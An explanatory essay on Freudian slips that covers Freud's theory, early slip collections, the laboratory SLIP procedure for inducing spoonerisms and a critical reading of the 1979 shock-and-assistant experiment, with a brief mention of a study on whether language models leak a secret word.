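# Freudian slips in the laboratory, and what accidental errors reveal about people and language models

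## What is a Freudian slip, and what exactly did Freud claim?

A slip of the tongue happens when a speaker accidentally says something other than what they meant to say. It is called a Freudian slip when someone attributes it to a thought or wish the speaker is holding back. The term is named after Sigmund Freud (1856–1939), the Viennese physician who founded psychoanalysis and who held that most small everyday mistakes have a meaning. His German term, *Fehlleistung* ("faulty performance"), also covers misreading, mishearing, forgetting a name or an appointment, and even losing a present from a person one has quarrelled with. Slips of the tongue were the cases he worked from when he set out the theory, and the ones psychologists later found ways to provoke in a laboratory.

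Freud's standard example concerns a president of the Austrian House of Deputies who, when opening a session, announced how many gentlemen were present and then declared the session "closed". In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, Freud (1901) thought it probable that the president expected little good from the session and wished he could end it, and that part of this thought came out in his sentence. In the same passage he noted that speakers often swap opposites anyway, because the two words are so closely associated in the mind. Either the wish or this ordinary association could explain the slip, and much of the later dispute is about these two kinds of explanation.

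### The kinds of slip

People who collect slips sort them by what went wrong. In a sound exchange, usually called a spoonerism, sounds from two words change places, so that "barn door" comes out as "darn bore". A single sound can also appear too early (an anticipation) or persist too long (a perseveration). A word substitution replaces the intended word with another. Cutler and Fay (1978), in their introduction to a new edition of *Versprechen und Verlesen*, the first extensive published collection of slips, give the examples of "never" for "always" (an opposite), "toes" for "fingers" (a related meaning) and "equivocal" for "equivalent" (a similar sound). A blend runs two words or phrases together, as when a man describing some unsavoury incidents combined "revealed" and "filthy" and said that certain facts were then "refilled".

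A translator substituted that last example for a German slip, and English versions of Freud contain many such substitutions. In the preface to his translation of *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, Brill wrote that he had modified or replaced some cases so that English readers could follow them.

The kinds of slip are not always easy to tell apart. Freud was once quoting his daughter a couplet about an ape biting into an apple, and began "The apel". He noted that this could be called a blend of "ape" and "apple", or "apple" arriving early. He also noted that he was repeating the line because his daughter had not listened the first time, and that he was impatient to be done with it. Freud cared about this impatience, which a linguist would leave out.

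### Two intentions and a compromise

Freud gave the theory its fullest form in the *Introductory Lectures on Psychoanalysis*, which he delivered in Vienna in 1915–16. He argued that a slip occurs when a speaker means to say one thing but has forced back another thought. That thought may contradict the intended remark, add to it, or be unrelated and left over from a minute earlier. It comes out anyway, by replacing an intended word, distorting it, or giving it a second meaning. Freud called the result a compromise because each intention partly succeeds and partly fails. The president's sentence, for example, still has the form of an opening announcement but contains the wrong word.

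One case from the lectures has all the parts of Freud's claim. Freud was walking in the Dolomites with two Viennese ladies, one of whom complained about tramping all day in the sun until one's blouse and things are soaked through. She hesitated slightly in the middle of the sentence. Then, speaking of getting home and changing, she said *nach Hose* (*Hose* means drawers) instead of *nach Hause* (home). Freud supposed that she had been about to list blouse, chemise and drawers, had omitted the drawers for the sake of propriety, and had then said the missing word a sentence later in place of one that sounded like it. The explanation is neat and quite possibly right, but Freud did not ask the lady whether it was.

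In his lectures, Freud called it the "indispensable condition" of any such slip that the speaker has first suppressed something he was going to say (quoted in *Freudian slips revisited*, Reason, 2000). He used "suppression" for very different situations, which he sorted by how much the speaker knows. The man who said "refilled" agreed that he had thought the incidents filthy and had stopped himself from saying so. Other speakers accept the disturbing thought as their own but had not noticed it before the slip. Still others deny it outright, and Freud's example was an after-dinner speaker who called on the company to hiccough (*aufstossen*) to the health of their chief when he meant to say drink (*anstossen*). Freud imagined asking him whether he secretly lacked respect for the chief and getting an angry denial, but he still held to his interpretation. He assumed that a person may have pushed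 a wish back so long ago that he no longer knows he has it.

The evidence gets weaker as the examples go on. The speaker who said "refilled" supplied the hidden thought, but Freud himself supplied both the thought behind the toast and the speaker's denial.

### Fatigue, similar sounds and the question of motive

Freud partly accepted the plainer explanations, that people slip more when they are tired, unwell, excited or distracted, and that similar words are easily confused. He allowed that when someone speaks quickly and inattentively, the laws by which sounds disturb one another might fully explain a slip. In the lectures he said he did not maintain that every mistake has a meaning, although he thought it probable. Reason calls this concession half-hearted.

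Freud replied that such factors make a slip easier but don't cause it, just as a path makes walking easier but a walker still needs a motive to take it. He compared blaming these factors to telling the police, after being robbed on a dark and lonely road, that darkness and loneliness took your watch, when the police should be looking for a thief.

The stronger argument here is that fatigue explains when a person is likely to slip, but not why they say one particular wrong word rather than another. Any theory of slips has to explain that choice. Resemblance in sound and meaning explains a fair part of it, however, because it narrows the possibilities to a handful of words.

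Freud's argument about the path is the weaker one. He argued that similarity between words can't be enough to cause a slip, because we use similar-sounding words all day without mixing them up. By the same reasoning, a suppressed thought can't be enough either, because people keep thoughts to themselves all day without blurting them out. A mechanism that nearly always works can occasionally fail without an extra cause. Reason places the lasting disagreement near this point, writing that many psychologists differ with Freud over whether the force behind a slip is an unconscious urge or mere habit.

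Freud's statements are also somewhat inconsistent. Suppression can't be indispensable if even a few slips come from tiredness or sound alone. A more charitable reading is that he meant hidden thoughts lie behind most slips, or at least a great many. Judging that claim requires a large collection of slips, including the dull ones.

### Meringer and Mayer

Two men in Vienna, the philologist Rudolf Meringer and the neurologist and psychiatrist Carl Mayer, had already done that. Their 1895 book, *Versprechen und Verlesen* (roughly "Misspeaking and Misreading"), gave Freud much of his material. Scholars usually treat it as the start of the study of speech errors, though Anwar, in *The legitimate fathers of speech errors*, traces that study back to medieval Arabic linguistics.

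Meringer wrote the text and did most of the collecting, over six years. According to Cutler and Fay, he recorded every slip he noticed as soon as it happened, when circumstances allowed, with as much context as he could. Most came from a regular lunch group whose members agreed to speak one at a time and to stop talking after a slip until Meringer had recorded it. Recording every slip matters because a collector who writes down only the striking ones gets a biased sample. Meringer's book is not entirely free of this bias. It includes jokes that were going around at the time, among them some of the book's indecent examples, but he marked them as jokes.

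Meringer explained slips by the way speech is built. He wrote that they take the cover off the clockwork and let us see the cogs. He thought some sounds in a word are stronger than others, the strongest being the first sound of the word, the first sound of its root syllable, and the stressed vowels. While a speaker prepares a phrase, the strong sounds come up before or after their proper place and disturb weaker ones. The resulting errors follow rules. When vowels change places, for instance, a stressed vowel trades only with another stressed vowel.

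Freud objected that differences in the strength of sounds can explain anticipations and echoes but not the substitution of one whole word for another. For such substitutions, Meringer proposed "hovering words", which the topic, the surroundings or the speaker's own preoccupations keep in the speaker's mind, and which may then enter a sentence where they don't belong. He also explained the president's slip before Freud did. Cutler and Fay report that Meringer, in a newspaper article of August 1900, attributed it to a secret wish that the session were already over.

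Freud and Meringer agreed that something on a speaker's mind can get into a sentence, but they disagreed about how often this happens and whether holding the thought back plays any part. Freud picked out eight of the thousands of slips in the collection for a psychoanalytic interpretation. Meringer replied in 1923 that exchanges and anticipations are bound to produce a taboo word now and then, but that in the vast majority of cases the same mechanisms produce harmless words or nonwords.

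This is a strong objection to finding meaning in a few hand-picked cases. It leaves open whether, across many slips, hidden thoughts make some errors slightly more likely. Testing that would require knowing what each speaker had in mind and comparing it with what other speakers had in mind, which nobody can do in casual conversation.

### Three claims of different strength

Freud's theory contains at least three claims. It helps to separate them before asking whether the theory is true, because evidence for the weakest provides very little support for the strongest.

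The *activation claim* is that whatever is active in the mind makes related slips more likely, whether or not it is secret or shameful. A hungry man, for example, should slip into food words more often. Meringer's hovering words already imply the claim, as do later theories of speech production in which excitation spreads between linked meanings, words and sounds. To test it, an experimenter would bring a topic to mind in some speakers, chosen at random, leave the rest alone, and count the slips related to the topic. The claim gains support if the first group makes more of these slips, and loses support if the rates are equal even though the topic really was on that group's minds. The experimenter must also count unrelated slips, since a flustered speaker may make more mistakes of every sort.

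The *concealment claim* is that knowingly holding something back makes related slips more likely. This is harder to test, because anyone who is hiding something also has it in mind, so the activation claim alone would predict extra slips. A useful test would compare people who have the same thing equally in mind, some with a reason to hide it and others free to mention it. More related slips among the hiders would support the concealment claim, while equal rates would suggest that activation alone explains the slips. The hiders might even slip less, since they have good reason to be careful, and that would count against the claim even more strongly.

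The effort of hiding something may itself keep it fresh in the mind, a possibility that is hard to rule out. Concealment would then increase the number of slips, as Freud expected, but through a more ordinary mechanism than a struggle between two intentions.

The *repression claim*, which is the distinctively psychoanalytic one, is that wishes speakers keep out of their own awareness cause slips. To support it, a researcher would need to establish the wish by some means other than the slip, preferably beforehand, and show that the speaker is unaware of the wish and not just keeping quiet about it. People with the wish would then have to make more slips related to it than people without it. The claim would be weakened if slips were related to what people knowingly think about and had no further connection with anything they are unaware of. A defender could still reply that the researcher had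 measured the wish badly.

A speaker's reaction can't settle whether a slip expressed a hidden wish. Meringer argued against Freud in 1908 that many people are extremely shocked to find they have said the opposite of what they meant. Cutler and Fay remark that he had not grasped how far the theory of repression reaches, since Freud would expect shock from someone who has hidden a wish from himself. But someone with no such wish would also be expected to be shocked.

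### Leak and noise

A single error is a *leak* if its content comes from something specific that the speaker normally withholds, and *noise* if its content can be explained without any withheld material. "Refilled" was a leak, if we believe the speaker's account of what he had stopped himself from saying. "Darn bore" is noise, as far as anyone can tell.

Noise in this sense need not be random. If a cook who has spent the morning on a menu says "soup" for "soap", what she was thinking about caused the slip, but it is still noise because she wasn't hiding those thoughts from anyone. A slip can be a leak even if the concealment claim is false, since a secret may get into a sentence merely because it was on the speaker's mind. The president's "closed" could be a leak or noise. He may have been hiding a wish to go home, or he may have simply said the opposite of the word he meant.

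Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) told seven models to keep a word secret while writing a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but for five of the seven, a model reading the stories could match word to story more often than chance.

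## How do experimenters make people slip on cue?

Later collectors of slips rarely had companions as cooperative as Meringer's lunch group. As Frisch and Wright explain in *The phonetics of phonological speech errors* (2002), the people who built the early collections wrote down errors they happened to hear, usually in conversations they were part of. People in a conversation listen for what the other person means, so they easily hear the intended word instead of the one spoken.

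Recordings show how many slips listeners miss. *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025) describes how 14 listeners, each with a month's training, collected English slips, mostly from about 360 hours of podcasts. They found an error every 2.4 minutes, but Alderete estimates that the speakers made one at least every 48.5 seconds, so the listeners caught about one in three. Listeners also report errors that aren't there. For a companion collection, described in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese* (Alderete, 2024), a second person checked all 3,678 errors that listeners submitted, and only 2,502 were kept. The rejected cases included false starts, changes of plan and speakers' habitual pronunciations.

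Listeners miss some kinds of speech error more often than others, which biases the collections they make. Alderete's team noted its first 1,112 English errors in live conversation and then switched to recordings. Exchanges of sounds or words make up 0.57% of the errors from recordings but 1.2% of the whole collection, which implies that they were about 6% of the errors noted live. This tenfold difference is more likely to arise because listeners readily notice exchanges, which spoil two words at once, than because speakers make more of them in live conversation. Alderete and Davies, in *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery in a Methodology* (2018), also found that collecting errors on the spot is more prone to bias, and that different listeners pick out different errors from the same recording.

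This bias is a particular problem for Freud's theory, because slips that sound like confessions are among the most noticeable. Even a collector who caught every slip could not vary what speakers have in mind, and would wait a long time for examples. Alderete's percentages work out to about 50 exchanges in 360 hours of recorded talk, or about one every seven hours.

### The SLIP procedure

In 1974 the psychologist Bernard Baars and the communication researcher Michael Motley introduced Spoonerisms of Laboratory-Induced Predisposition, or SLIP, a way to provoke spoonerisms. According to Nooteboom and Quené (2008), in *Self-monitoring and feedback*, the idea came from a familiar trick. If you ask someone to repeat the word "poke" many times and then ask what the white of an egg is called, they may well answer "yolk", which is wrong but rhymes with "poke".

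The SLIP procedure does something similar with the order of sounds. A participant sits at a screen and silently reads pairs of words, which appear one after another at a rate of roughly one a second:

dog bone
dust ball
dead bug
deer back
doll bed

In every pair the first word begins with *d* and the second with *b*. The next pair is the target, "barn door", which has these sounds in the opposite order. Nothing on the screen marks it as special. About a second later, a buzzer or a row of question marks cues the participant to say the last pair aloud. Most people say "barn door", but now and then someone says "darn bore".

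The earlier pairs have primed the order *d* then *b*, making that order easier to retrieve. The participant has the right sounds ready for "barn door" but puts the first consonants in the order they have just practised, leaving the rest of each word in place. The priming is stronger if the last pair before the target also has the target's vowels. "Dark bone" would be a strong prime for "barn door" because it already contains most of "darn bore".

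Participants must not be able to predict which pair they will have to say, or they could ignore the others. Experimenters therefore mix in filler items. Nooteboom and Quené used 46 fillers, with zero to four pairs before the signal. *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* describes a German version in which one to four priming pairs came before the target.

A cover story helps too. In *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (2023), Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues told 55 psychology students in Brussels that the experiment was about memory for word sequences. They asked the students to remember as many word pairs as possible for a later test, and to say a pair aloud only when they heard a sound. Afterwards the students spent ten minutes writing down the pairs they remembered, but this test served only to maintain the cover story. The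 story gives people a reason to read every pair, and presumably keeps them from guarding against slips.

People slip more often when they have less time to answer. Nooteboom and Quené showed the question marks for 900 milliseconds and urged people to start speaking before the loud buzz that followed. Their survey of earlier experiments includes figures from the psychologist Gary Dell for three time limits, with 880 trials at each. Dell's participants exchanged both consonants 39 times when they had half a second to answer, 26 times when they had 700 milliseconds, and 7 times when they had a full second. Thieffry and colleagues allowed two and a half seconds, which may be one reason they got few slips.

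To show that the priming pairs cause the slips, an experimenter has to also present the same targets without priming. Nooteboom and Quené did this with 102 Dutch speakers. Each target pair appeared once after pairs that primed an exchange and once after pairs that did not, for 3,672 trials of each kind. The participants produced 86 complete spoonerisms with priming and 5 without.

With identical lists for every participant, an experimenter can use the same procedure to test the activation claim.

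### What counts as a slip?

Participants get a target pair wrong in many ways besides the planned one. The table lists Nooteboom and Quené's response categories, using "barn door" as the example, and the number of responses in each from the Dutch experiment.

| Response to "barn door" | Category | With priming | Without priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barn door" | correct | 3,186 | 3,369 |
| "darn bore" | completed spoonerism | 86 | 5 |
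| "d… barn door" | interrupted spoonerism | 108 | 12 |
| "darn door" | anticipation | 6 | 9 |
| "barn bore" | perseveration | 1 | 0 |
| "dark board" | competing error | 94 | 7 |
| "goat ball" | miscellaneous | 122 | 203 |
| nothing | no response | 69 | 67 |

The slip rate depends on which of these rows we count. Completed spoonerisms alone occurred on 2.3% of the primed trials. Including interrupted ones raises the rate to 5.3%, and counting every error that begins with the second word's consonant raises it to 8%.

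Researchers often report "full" and "partial" exchanges, but they don't agree on what "partial" means. Nooteboom and Quené found that Dell used it only for interrupted spoonerisms, while the psychologist Robert Hartsuiker and his colleagues used it only for anticipations and perseverations. Baars and Motley's early definition covered interruptions and possibly the other two as well. Researchers can therefore report the same rate of partial exchanges in two experiments even if they counted entirely different errors.

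Thieffry and colleagues counted a slip whenever at least one sound moved as the experimenters intended. Their participants slipped 37 times in 3,520 trials, or about 1%. Only 10 of the 37 slips were complete exchanges, so counting only those would have lowered the rate to 0.3%. The participants also made 162 errors unrelated to the priming and said nothing on 37 trials.

In the published experiments that Nooteboom and Quené surveyed, full exchanges occurred on 0.8% to 8.2% of trials. An early description of the procedure gave a rate of up to 30% of the designated word pairs for an average participant, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless it counted many errors besides full exchanges.

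The choice of participants also affects the rate. Of the 55 students in Brussels, 33 never slipped. Counting only the trials of the 22 who did raises the rate from 1% to 2.6%. Selecting such people in advance would raise it less, since some of the 22 probably slipped by chance and would not do so again. Some experimenters do test people beforehand and keep the ones who slip readily. This is a sensible way to get enough errors to analyse, but the results then apply to people prone to slips, and the rate can't be compared with one from an unselected group.

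Word pairs differ as much as people in how many slips they produce. In the Brussels experiment, one of the 64 target pairs produced 9 of the 37 slips, and 46 pairs produced none. With so few slips, a difference between two conditions may be due to a handful of people and a couple of phrases that are unusually easy to get wrong.

### Misspeaking, misreading and misremembering

A participant who says "darn bore" may not have made a slip of the tongue. After five pairs with *d* before *b*, she may have misread "barn door" and said what she thought she saw. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* raises this possibility, noting that the task relies heavily on silent reading. Or she may have read the pair correctly but lost track of it before the signal came. The memory cover story makes this more plausible, because participants are asked to remember dozens of similar pairs at once. In either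 case, she would have said what she meant, and her error would be evidence about reading or memory instead of speech.

The best evidence against both explanations comes from the interrupted spoonerisms. Nooteboom and Quené report that, of 128 interruptions, 117 were followed by the correct pair. Someone who says "d… barn door" has evidently read "barn door" and still remembers it. Nooteboom and Quené add that the stray first sound is often too short for the speaker to have heard it and reacted, so the speaker must have detected the error before saying it. A few completed spoonerisms may well be misreadings, but the same priming pairs produce both completed and interrupted spoonerisms, and it would be odd if they disrupted reading in one case and speech in the other.

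The competing errors are harder to interpret. A participant might see "gas bait" as a priming pair, then "bad game" as the target, and say "gas bait". This looks like a memory failure, and researchers have often discarded such responses. Nooteboom and Quené suggest that many of them began as spoonerisms: the speaker silently prepared "gad bame", noticed that something was wrong, and switched to another pair beginning with *g*. As evidence, they note that competing errors took longer than completed spoonerisms (591 against 561 milliseconds on average) and hardly ever occurred without priming.

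That last point is weaker than it looks, because only the priming lists contain pairs that begin with the target's second consonant. Simply repeating an earlier pair therefore counts as a "competing" error after a priming list and a "miscellaneous" one after any other list. The counts fit this simpler explanation rather well, since the two categories together come to 216 errors with priming and 210 without. However, Nooteboom (2005) found that such replacements were more frequent when the primed spoonerism would have been nonsense than when it would have been real words. We would not expect this from forgetting alone. Some of these errors are probably rejected spoonerisms and others lapses of memory, but we can't tell which from a single response.

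### Are induced slips like natural ones?

Even if participants really misspeak, their errors may differ from everyday slips because they are saying isolated word pairs under time pressure, with no one to talk to and nothing they want to say.

Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Cascading activation in phonological planning and articulation*, compared natural and induced slips by measuring how speakers pronounced them. Earlier laboratory work had found that when someone says *b* in place of *p*, the *b* sounds slightly like a *p*, as if the intended sound still had some effect. The 2021 study measured the delay between the release of the lips or tongue and the moment the vocal cords start vibrating, which is short for *b*, *d* and *g* and longer for *p*, *t* and *k*. In 86 slips from podcasts, an accidental *b*, *d* or *g* had an average delay of 14 milliseconds, against 12 when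 the same speakers had intended the sound. In nearly 10,000 slips from tongue-twister experiments ("pin bin bin pin", said fast), the figures were 25.3 and 21.1. The intended sound affected pronunciation in both settings, with no statistically significant difference in the size of the effect.

This is only partly reassuring. The trace was somewhat larger in the laboratory, and 86 natural slips are too few to rule out a modest difference. The induced slips also came from tongue twisters, in which people rapidly repeat alternating movements, not from the SLIP procedure.

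People clearly make different errors in the two settings. Nooteboom and Quené's participants each spent about 16 minutes on the task and produced one completed spoonerism for roughly every 19 minutes of testing, while Alderete's recordings contain an exchange of any kind only about once in seven hours. The procedure therefore can't measure how often people make spoonerisms in ordinary life, but it is much better suited to testing whether a change in the situation makes them more or less frequent.

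The technique also produces only exchanges of consonants, which are not the kind of slip Freud mostly wrote about. Such an exchange could not have produced the president's "closed". Experimenters can provoke some other errors in the same general way, by making two plans compete. For word exchanges, they have people prepare a sentence with two phrases, then signal at the last moment that the phrases should come in the opposite order. A word from one phrase sometimes ends up in the other. They have also induced errors of action by getting people ready for two movements at once, which sometimes produces a blend of the two.

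## Does what is on a person's mind change which slips they make?

Motley and Baars started with words, which are easier to control than thoughts. In 1976, two years after introducing the SLIP procedure, they tested whether people are more likely to make a slip when they have just read something related to its meaning. They added word pairs related in meaning to the phrase the slip would produce to the usual priming pairs, which work through sound. In an invented example, a list designed to turn "barn door" into "darn bore" might also include "tedious guest", which brings boredom to mind without priming *d* before *b*.

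The added pairs made the matching slips more frequent. Baars (1985), in *Empirical evidence for a global workspace theory of voluntary control*, describes this as an increase in slips that the sounds had already primed. The result doesn't show whether "tedious guest" could make anyone say "darn bore" without the other pairs.

This supports a very mild form of the activation claim. The participants had read the related words moments earlier, in the same list, and had no reason to hide them. To test something closer to Freud's idea, the experimenters had to give people something to think about that wasn't on the screen.

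### The 1979 experiment

In 1979 Motley and Baars's research group reported an experiment in which the topic came from the participants' situation. Gorvett (2016) describes it in *What Freudian slips really reveal about your mind*, drawing partly on an interview with Motley.

The participants were heterosexual men in three groups. A middle-aged professor greeted two of the groups. The experimenters attached electrodes to the fingers of the men in one group, connected them to a machine that could deliver mild shocks, and told the men they had a 70% chance of getting one. Motley says this was a lie. The other group, the neutral one, heard nothing about shocks. The third group met a female assistant in a very short skirt and a translucent blouse, which Motley says went to "the limits of what one might expect on campus".

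Everyone then did the usual SLIP task, with lists that contained equal opportunities for slips about electricity and sex. The examples below come from Gorvett, Baars and a short account published by Edge Hill University.

| Pair on the screen | Slip | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| "shad bock" | "bad shock" | electricity |
| "worst cottage" | "cursed wattage" | electricity |
| "past fashion" | "fast passion" | sex |
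| "sappy hex" | "happy sex" | sex |
| "lake muv" | "make love" | sex |
| "goxi furl" | "foxy girl" | sex |
| "bine fody" | "fine body" | sex |

The men who expected a shock made more of the electricity slips, and the men who met the assistant made more of the sexual ones. The neutral group made both kinds equally often. Gorvett adds that the men who met the assistant made no more slips overall than the neutral group.

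Motley, in his interview, and Baars, in his 1985 summary, report the direction of the effect but not its size. Even a small shift would support the activation claim, but only a large one would suggest that preoccupations account for many everyday slips.

The accounts also differ on the threat. According to Language Log's *Freudian slip of the week* (2024), which reproduces the linguist Mark Liberman's lecture notes, the experimenters told the men that they would get mild shocks if they performed badly. Men who believed this would have had a reason to guard against every slip. In Motley's version, the shock was a matter of chance, so careful speech would not have helped. Motley worked on the study, so his version is probably more accurate, although he was recalling it more than 35 years later.

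### What the crossed design rules out

The experimenters gave all three groups the same opportunities for both kinds of slip. If they had tested only the men with electrodes and found more electricity slips than sexual ones, we couldn't tell whether the electrodes were the reason. "Bad shock" may simply be an easier mistake than "fast passion", or people may be better at stopping themselves from saying something sexual. But either difference should appear in every group, including the neutral one.

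The experimenters also needed two groups with different things on their minds. A man expecting an electric shock may make more mistakes of every sort, and so may a man who is attracted to the assistant. But a general increase in mistakes would have raised both kinds of slip in both groups, so it can't explain why one group made more electricity slips and the other made more sexual ones.

We can subtract the number of sexual slips from the number of electricity slips in each group, then subtract the result for the group with the assistant from the result for the shock group. If electricity phrases are easier to get wrong, both results rise by the same amount, and the second subtraction removes it. If one group is clumsier, it makes equally many extra slips of each kind, which cancel in the first subtraction. The remainder measures how much each situation favoured its own kind of slip. The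 cancellation is exact only if these influences simply add together, but neither could make electricity slips more common in one group and sexual slips more common in the other.

Gorvett's remark that the men with the assistant made no more slips overall fits this reading, but it is slightly puzzling. Each target pair has only one planned spoonerism, so thinking about sex can't make a man who sees "shad bock" say "happy sex" instead of "bad shock". Extra sexual slips should therefore have raised the total unless the men made fewer slips of other kinds. They may have done so, or the rise may have been too small to stand out in the total.

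### What the design leaves open

The experimenters had told the shock group that they might get a shock, so a participant who turned "shad bock" into "bad shock" was repeating a word heard a few minutes earlier. This could be the word priming that Motley and Baars had already demonstrated in 1976, with the instructions in place of the list. "Cursed wattage" is more informative because its words are related to the threat but probably weren't part of it. The group with the assistant provides better evidence still, since her clothes could bring sex to mind without anyone mentioning it.

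Baars treats the two kinds of priming as fundamentally similar. He writes that priming can come from the speaker's physical and social surroundings as well as from language, and he considers spreading activation as a way to model both. On this view, the electrodes and the short skirt primed slips in the same way as "tedious guest". That may well be right, but it makes the effect seem much less Freudian.

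Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment. A student with electrodes on his fingers who keeps seeing phrases that almost mention electricity could easily work out that the experimenter is interested in the connection. He might then play along, or he might expect such phrases and be quicker to find them. The short time for answering makes it difficult to play along deliberately, but it does much less to stop expectation from affecting what he reads or prepares to say before the buzzer sounds.

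Such expectations matter most for nonsense pairs. Someone worried about a shock may glance at "shad bock" and read it as "bad shock". Gorvett describes the electricity errors as misreadings. If so, the man's worry affected his reading rather than his speech. Misreading is less of a concern for "worst cottage" and "past fashion", which consist of real words. It would help to know whether the effect was equally strong for both kinds of pair.

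Arousal is harder to separate from the content of the men's thoughts. The crossed design rules out arousal as a cause of more slips in general, but fear might strengthen thoughts about danger in particular, and sexual excitement thoughts about sex. An experimenter could test whether calmly thinking about electricity produces the same slips by adding a group that had just read a dull article about household wiring. If this group made as many electricity slips as the frightened men, having the topic in mind would be enough. If it made fewer, the emotion would seem to matter too.

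The shock and neutral groups both met the professor, which makes the comparison between them fairly clean. The men in the third group met someone of a different age and sex, who may also have spoken to them differently. These differences could explain the result only if they increased sexual slips in particular, and it is not obvious how most of them would. Still, if only one assistant ran that group, the result might depend partly on her. Language Log also says it isn't clear whether the experimenters considered the men's sexual preferences, whereas Gorvett calls all of them heterosexual. If some were not, the assistant's effect on the remaining men must have been larger than the group's average suggests.

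### Sad moods and missing words

Baars and a colleague, Jabbour, took the same approach to mood in 1984. They put participants into a depressed mood with the Velten procedure, in which people read increasingly gloomy statements about themselves. The participants then made significantly more slips such as "feel down" for "deel fown" and "was a jerk" for "juzz a werk".

This extends the effect to a third topic and to an inner state, without using electrodes or an assistant. But the Velten procedure has participants read statements, and statements about feeling worthless contain many words and ideas related to "feel down". The participants may have slipped because they were sad or because they had just read about sadness. The experimenters could have separated the two by having another group proofread the same statements, which would expose them to the words but affect their mood less.

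Gorvett reports that in another version of the experiment with the assistant, Motley asked participants to complete the sentence "The old hillbilly kept his moonshine in a big …". Several words would fit, including "barrel", "jar" and "pitcher", but the men who felt attracted to the assistant chose "jugs" more often than not. Motley says the word is doubly primed, because it suits the moonshine and is also slang for breasts. He thinks something similar happens in Freudian slips.

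The completed sentence isn't a slip, since the men meant to say "jugs" and it was a good answer. But it resembles many of Freud's examples more than a spoonerism does, because the participant is choosing among whole words. It also shows how a preoccupation could influence someone's speech without causing an error. When several words are about equally suitable, a small influence may decide which one the person says.

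But this comparison is weaker than the one between the three groups. Gorvett describes the result in terms of how attracted the men felt, which an experimenter can't assign at random. Men who are readily attracted to an assistant may also readily think of "jugs", whether or not she is in the room. It would be better to compare men assigned to meet her with men assigned to meet the professor.

### Who supplied the thought?

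In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the topic, brought it to the participants' minds, and chose the words. Without a list designed to produce "fast passion", a man would have been very unlikely to say it, however attractive he found the assistant.

Freud heard a slip and inferred the thought behind it, whereas the experimenters gave the men something to think about and then looked for slips. They didn't measure the struggle that Freud's theory requires, which Reason describes as one between a wish and the desire to keep it hidden. Motley and Baars's result therefore supports the activation claim, but it doesn't show that the men were hiding anything, let alone that they had wishes they were unaware of.

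The men in the shock group had nothing to conceal, because the experimenters had openly told them about the shock. They still made more slips about electricity. A slip like "bad shock" therefore didn't reveal a hidden thought, and at least half of the experiment produced its effect without a secret.

The results from the group with the assistant are more ambiguous. A student who finds an experimenter attractive will usually keep this to himself, so "fast passion" could have revealed a thought he was hiding. But the shock group shows that a topic can increase related slips without any concealment, and there is no reason to think sex is an exception. If concealment also increases slips, one might expect a stronger effect in the group with the assistant than in the shock group. That comparison would still be unreliable, because the experimenters could not ensure that sex was on one group's mind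 exactly as much as electricity was on the other's.

A defender of Freud could reply that the experimenters had no choice, because nobody can assign repressed wishes to people at random, and anything an experimenter can plant in a few minutes is bound to be shallow. This is a fair point about how hard it is to test the repression claim, but it is also a reason not to cite this experiment in support of that claim. The experiment does offer Freud more modest support by showing that a speaker's concerns can affect which sound errors they make, which a theory based on sound alone would not predict. *Personality and Situational Influences upon Verbal Slips* (Baars, Motley and Camden, 1979) was an attempt to get closer to testing the repression claim by also considering participants' personalities.

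The experimenters labelled "bad shock" an electricity slip and "foxy girl" a sexual slip before anyone said them. This is good practice because it stops anyone from choosing a meaning afterwards to suit the result. In ordinary life, however, the same words may be meaningful for only some speakers. Thieffry and colleagues contrast "barn door", which earlier researchers used as a neutral slip, with a story about a bored man in a conference audience. He wanted the door closed so that he could hear the speaker better, but he asked people to "close the bore". An experimenter who had classed "bore" as neutral would have missed the insult.

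The story is a good reason not to assume that a list of neutral phrases is neutral for everyone. It is also the sort of hand-picked case Meringer complained about. Because "door" and "bore" rhyme, people who aren't bored can mix them up too.

Readers of the 1979 experiment have drawn different conclusions from it. Liberman, in the Language Log notes, first writes that it shows genuinely Freudian slips do happen, then restates this as a claim that slips can tend towards topics on the speaker's mind. The evidence supports only the second claim. Motley told Gorvett that he thinks some slips are Freudian, but not all. In the same article, the speech-error researcher Robert Hartsuiker called the evidence for real Freudian slips "very, very limited indeed". The two may disagree less than they seem to, because Motley thinks such slips happen when thinking about something prepares the related words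 for use, and Hartsuiker could accept that explanation while still questioning what makes the slips Freudian.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

The most notable doubts about the effect came from one of its discoverers. *Experimental Slips and Human Error*, a volume edited by Baars (1992), includes a chapter he wrote with Cohen, Bower and Berry, "Some Caveats on Testing the Freudian Slip Hypothesis: Problems in Systematic Replication". Baars had little to gain from publicising such problems, since he had helped to invent the procedure and had cited the shock experiment as an established result only seven years earlier.

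Psychologists usually distinguish direct replications, which repeat the original study as closely as possible, from systematic ones, which deliberately change some features to see whether the result still holds. Both matter here. An effect that appears only with certain phrases or one particular assistant would be real but weak evidence about everyday speech.

Such an effect would be hard to detect. At the 2.3% rate of completed spoonerisms in Nooteboom and Quené's experiment, a neutral group with 300 trials on sexual targets would produce about seven slips. If the assistant's presence doubled the rate, another group with the same number of trials would produce about 14. A difference of seven between such small counts often arises by chance, and a standard statistical test would miss the doubling more often than not. The real chance of detecting it is even lower, because the calculation assumes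 that every trial is independent, whereas slips tend to come from a few people and a few phrases.

If a small experiment failed to repeat the result, that would therefore be only weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. But when slips are rare, a small study reaches statistical significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the difference, so the first published result probably overstates the effect. We can't judge how serious this problem was in 1979 without the number of trials and slips in each group.

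There is no known direct replication of the three-group experiment. Thieffry and colleagues used the same procedure in 2023, but they compared taboo phrases with neutral ones and looked at differences between people. They didn't give one group a worry that another group lacked, so their results can't confirm or refute the effect of the situation.

*The lexical bias effect is modulated by context* re-examines another experiment by the same group. In that 1975 study, Baars, Motley and Donald MacKay found that slips were especially likely to form real words when the list contained some real words, but not when it consisted entirely of nonsense. The later paper identifies methodological problems in the experiment but still concludes that context matters, though it rejects the usual explanation. The shock experiment's result could likewise hold up while its explanation does not, but someone would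 have to run it again to find out.

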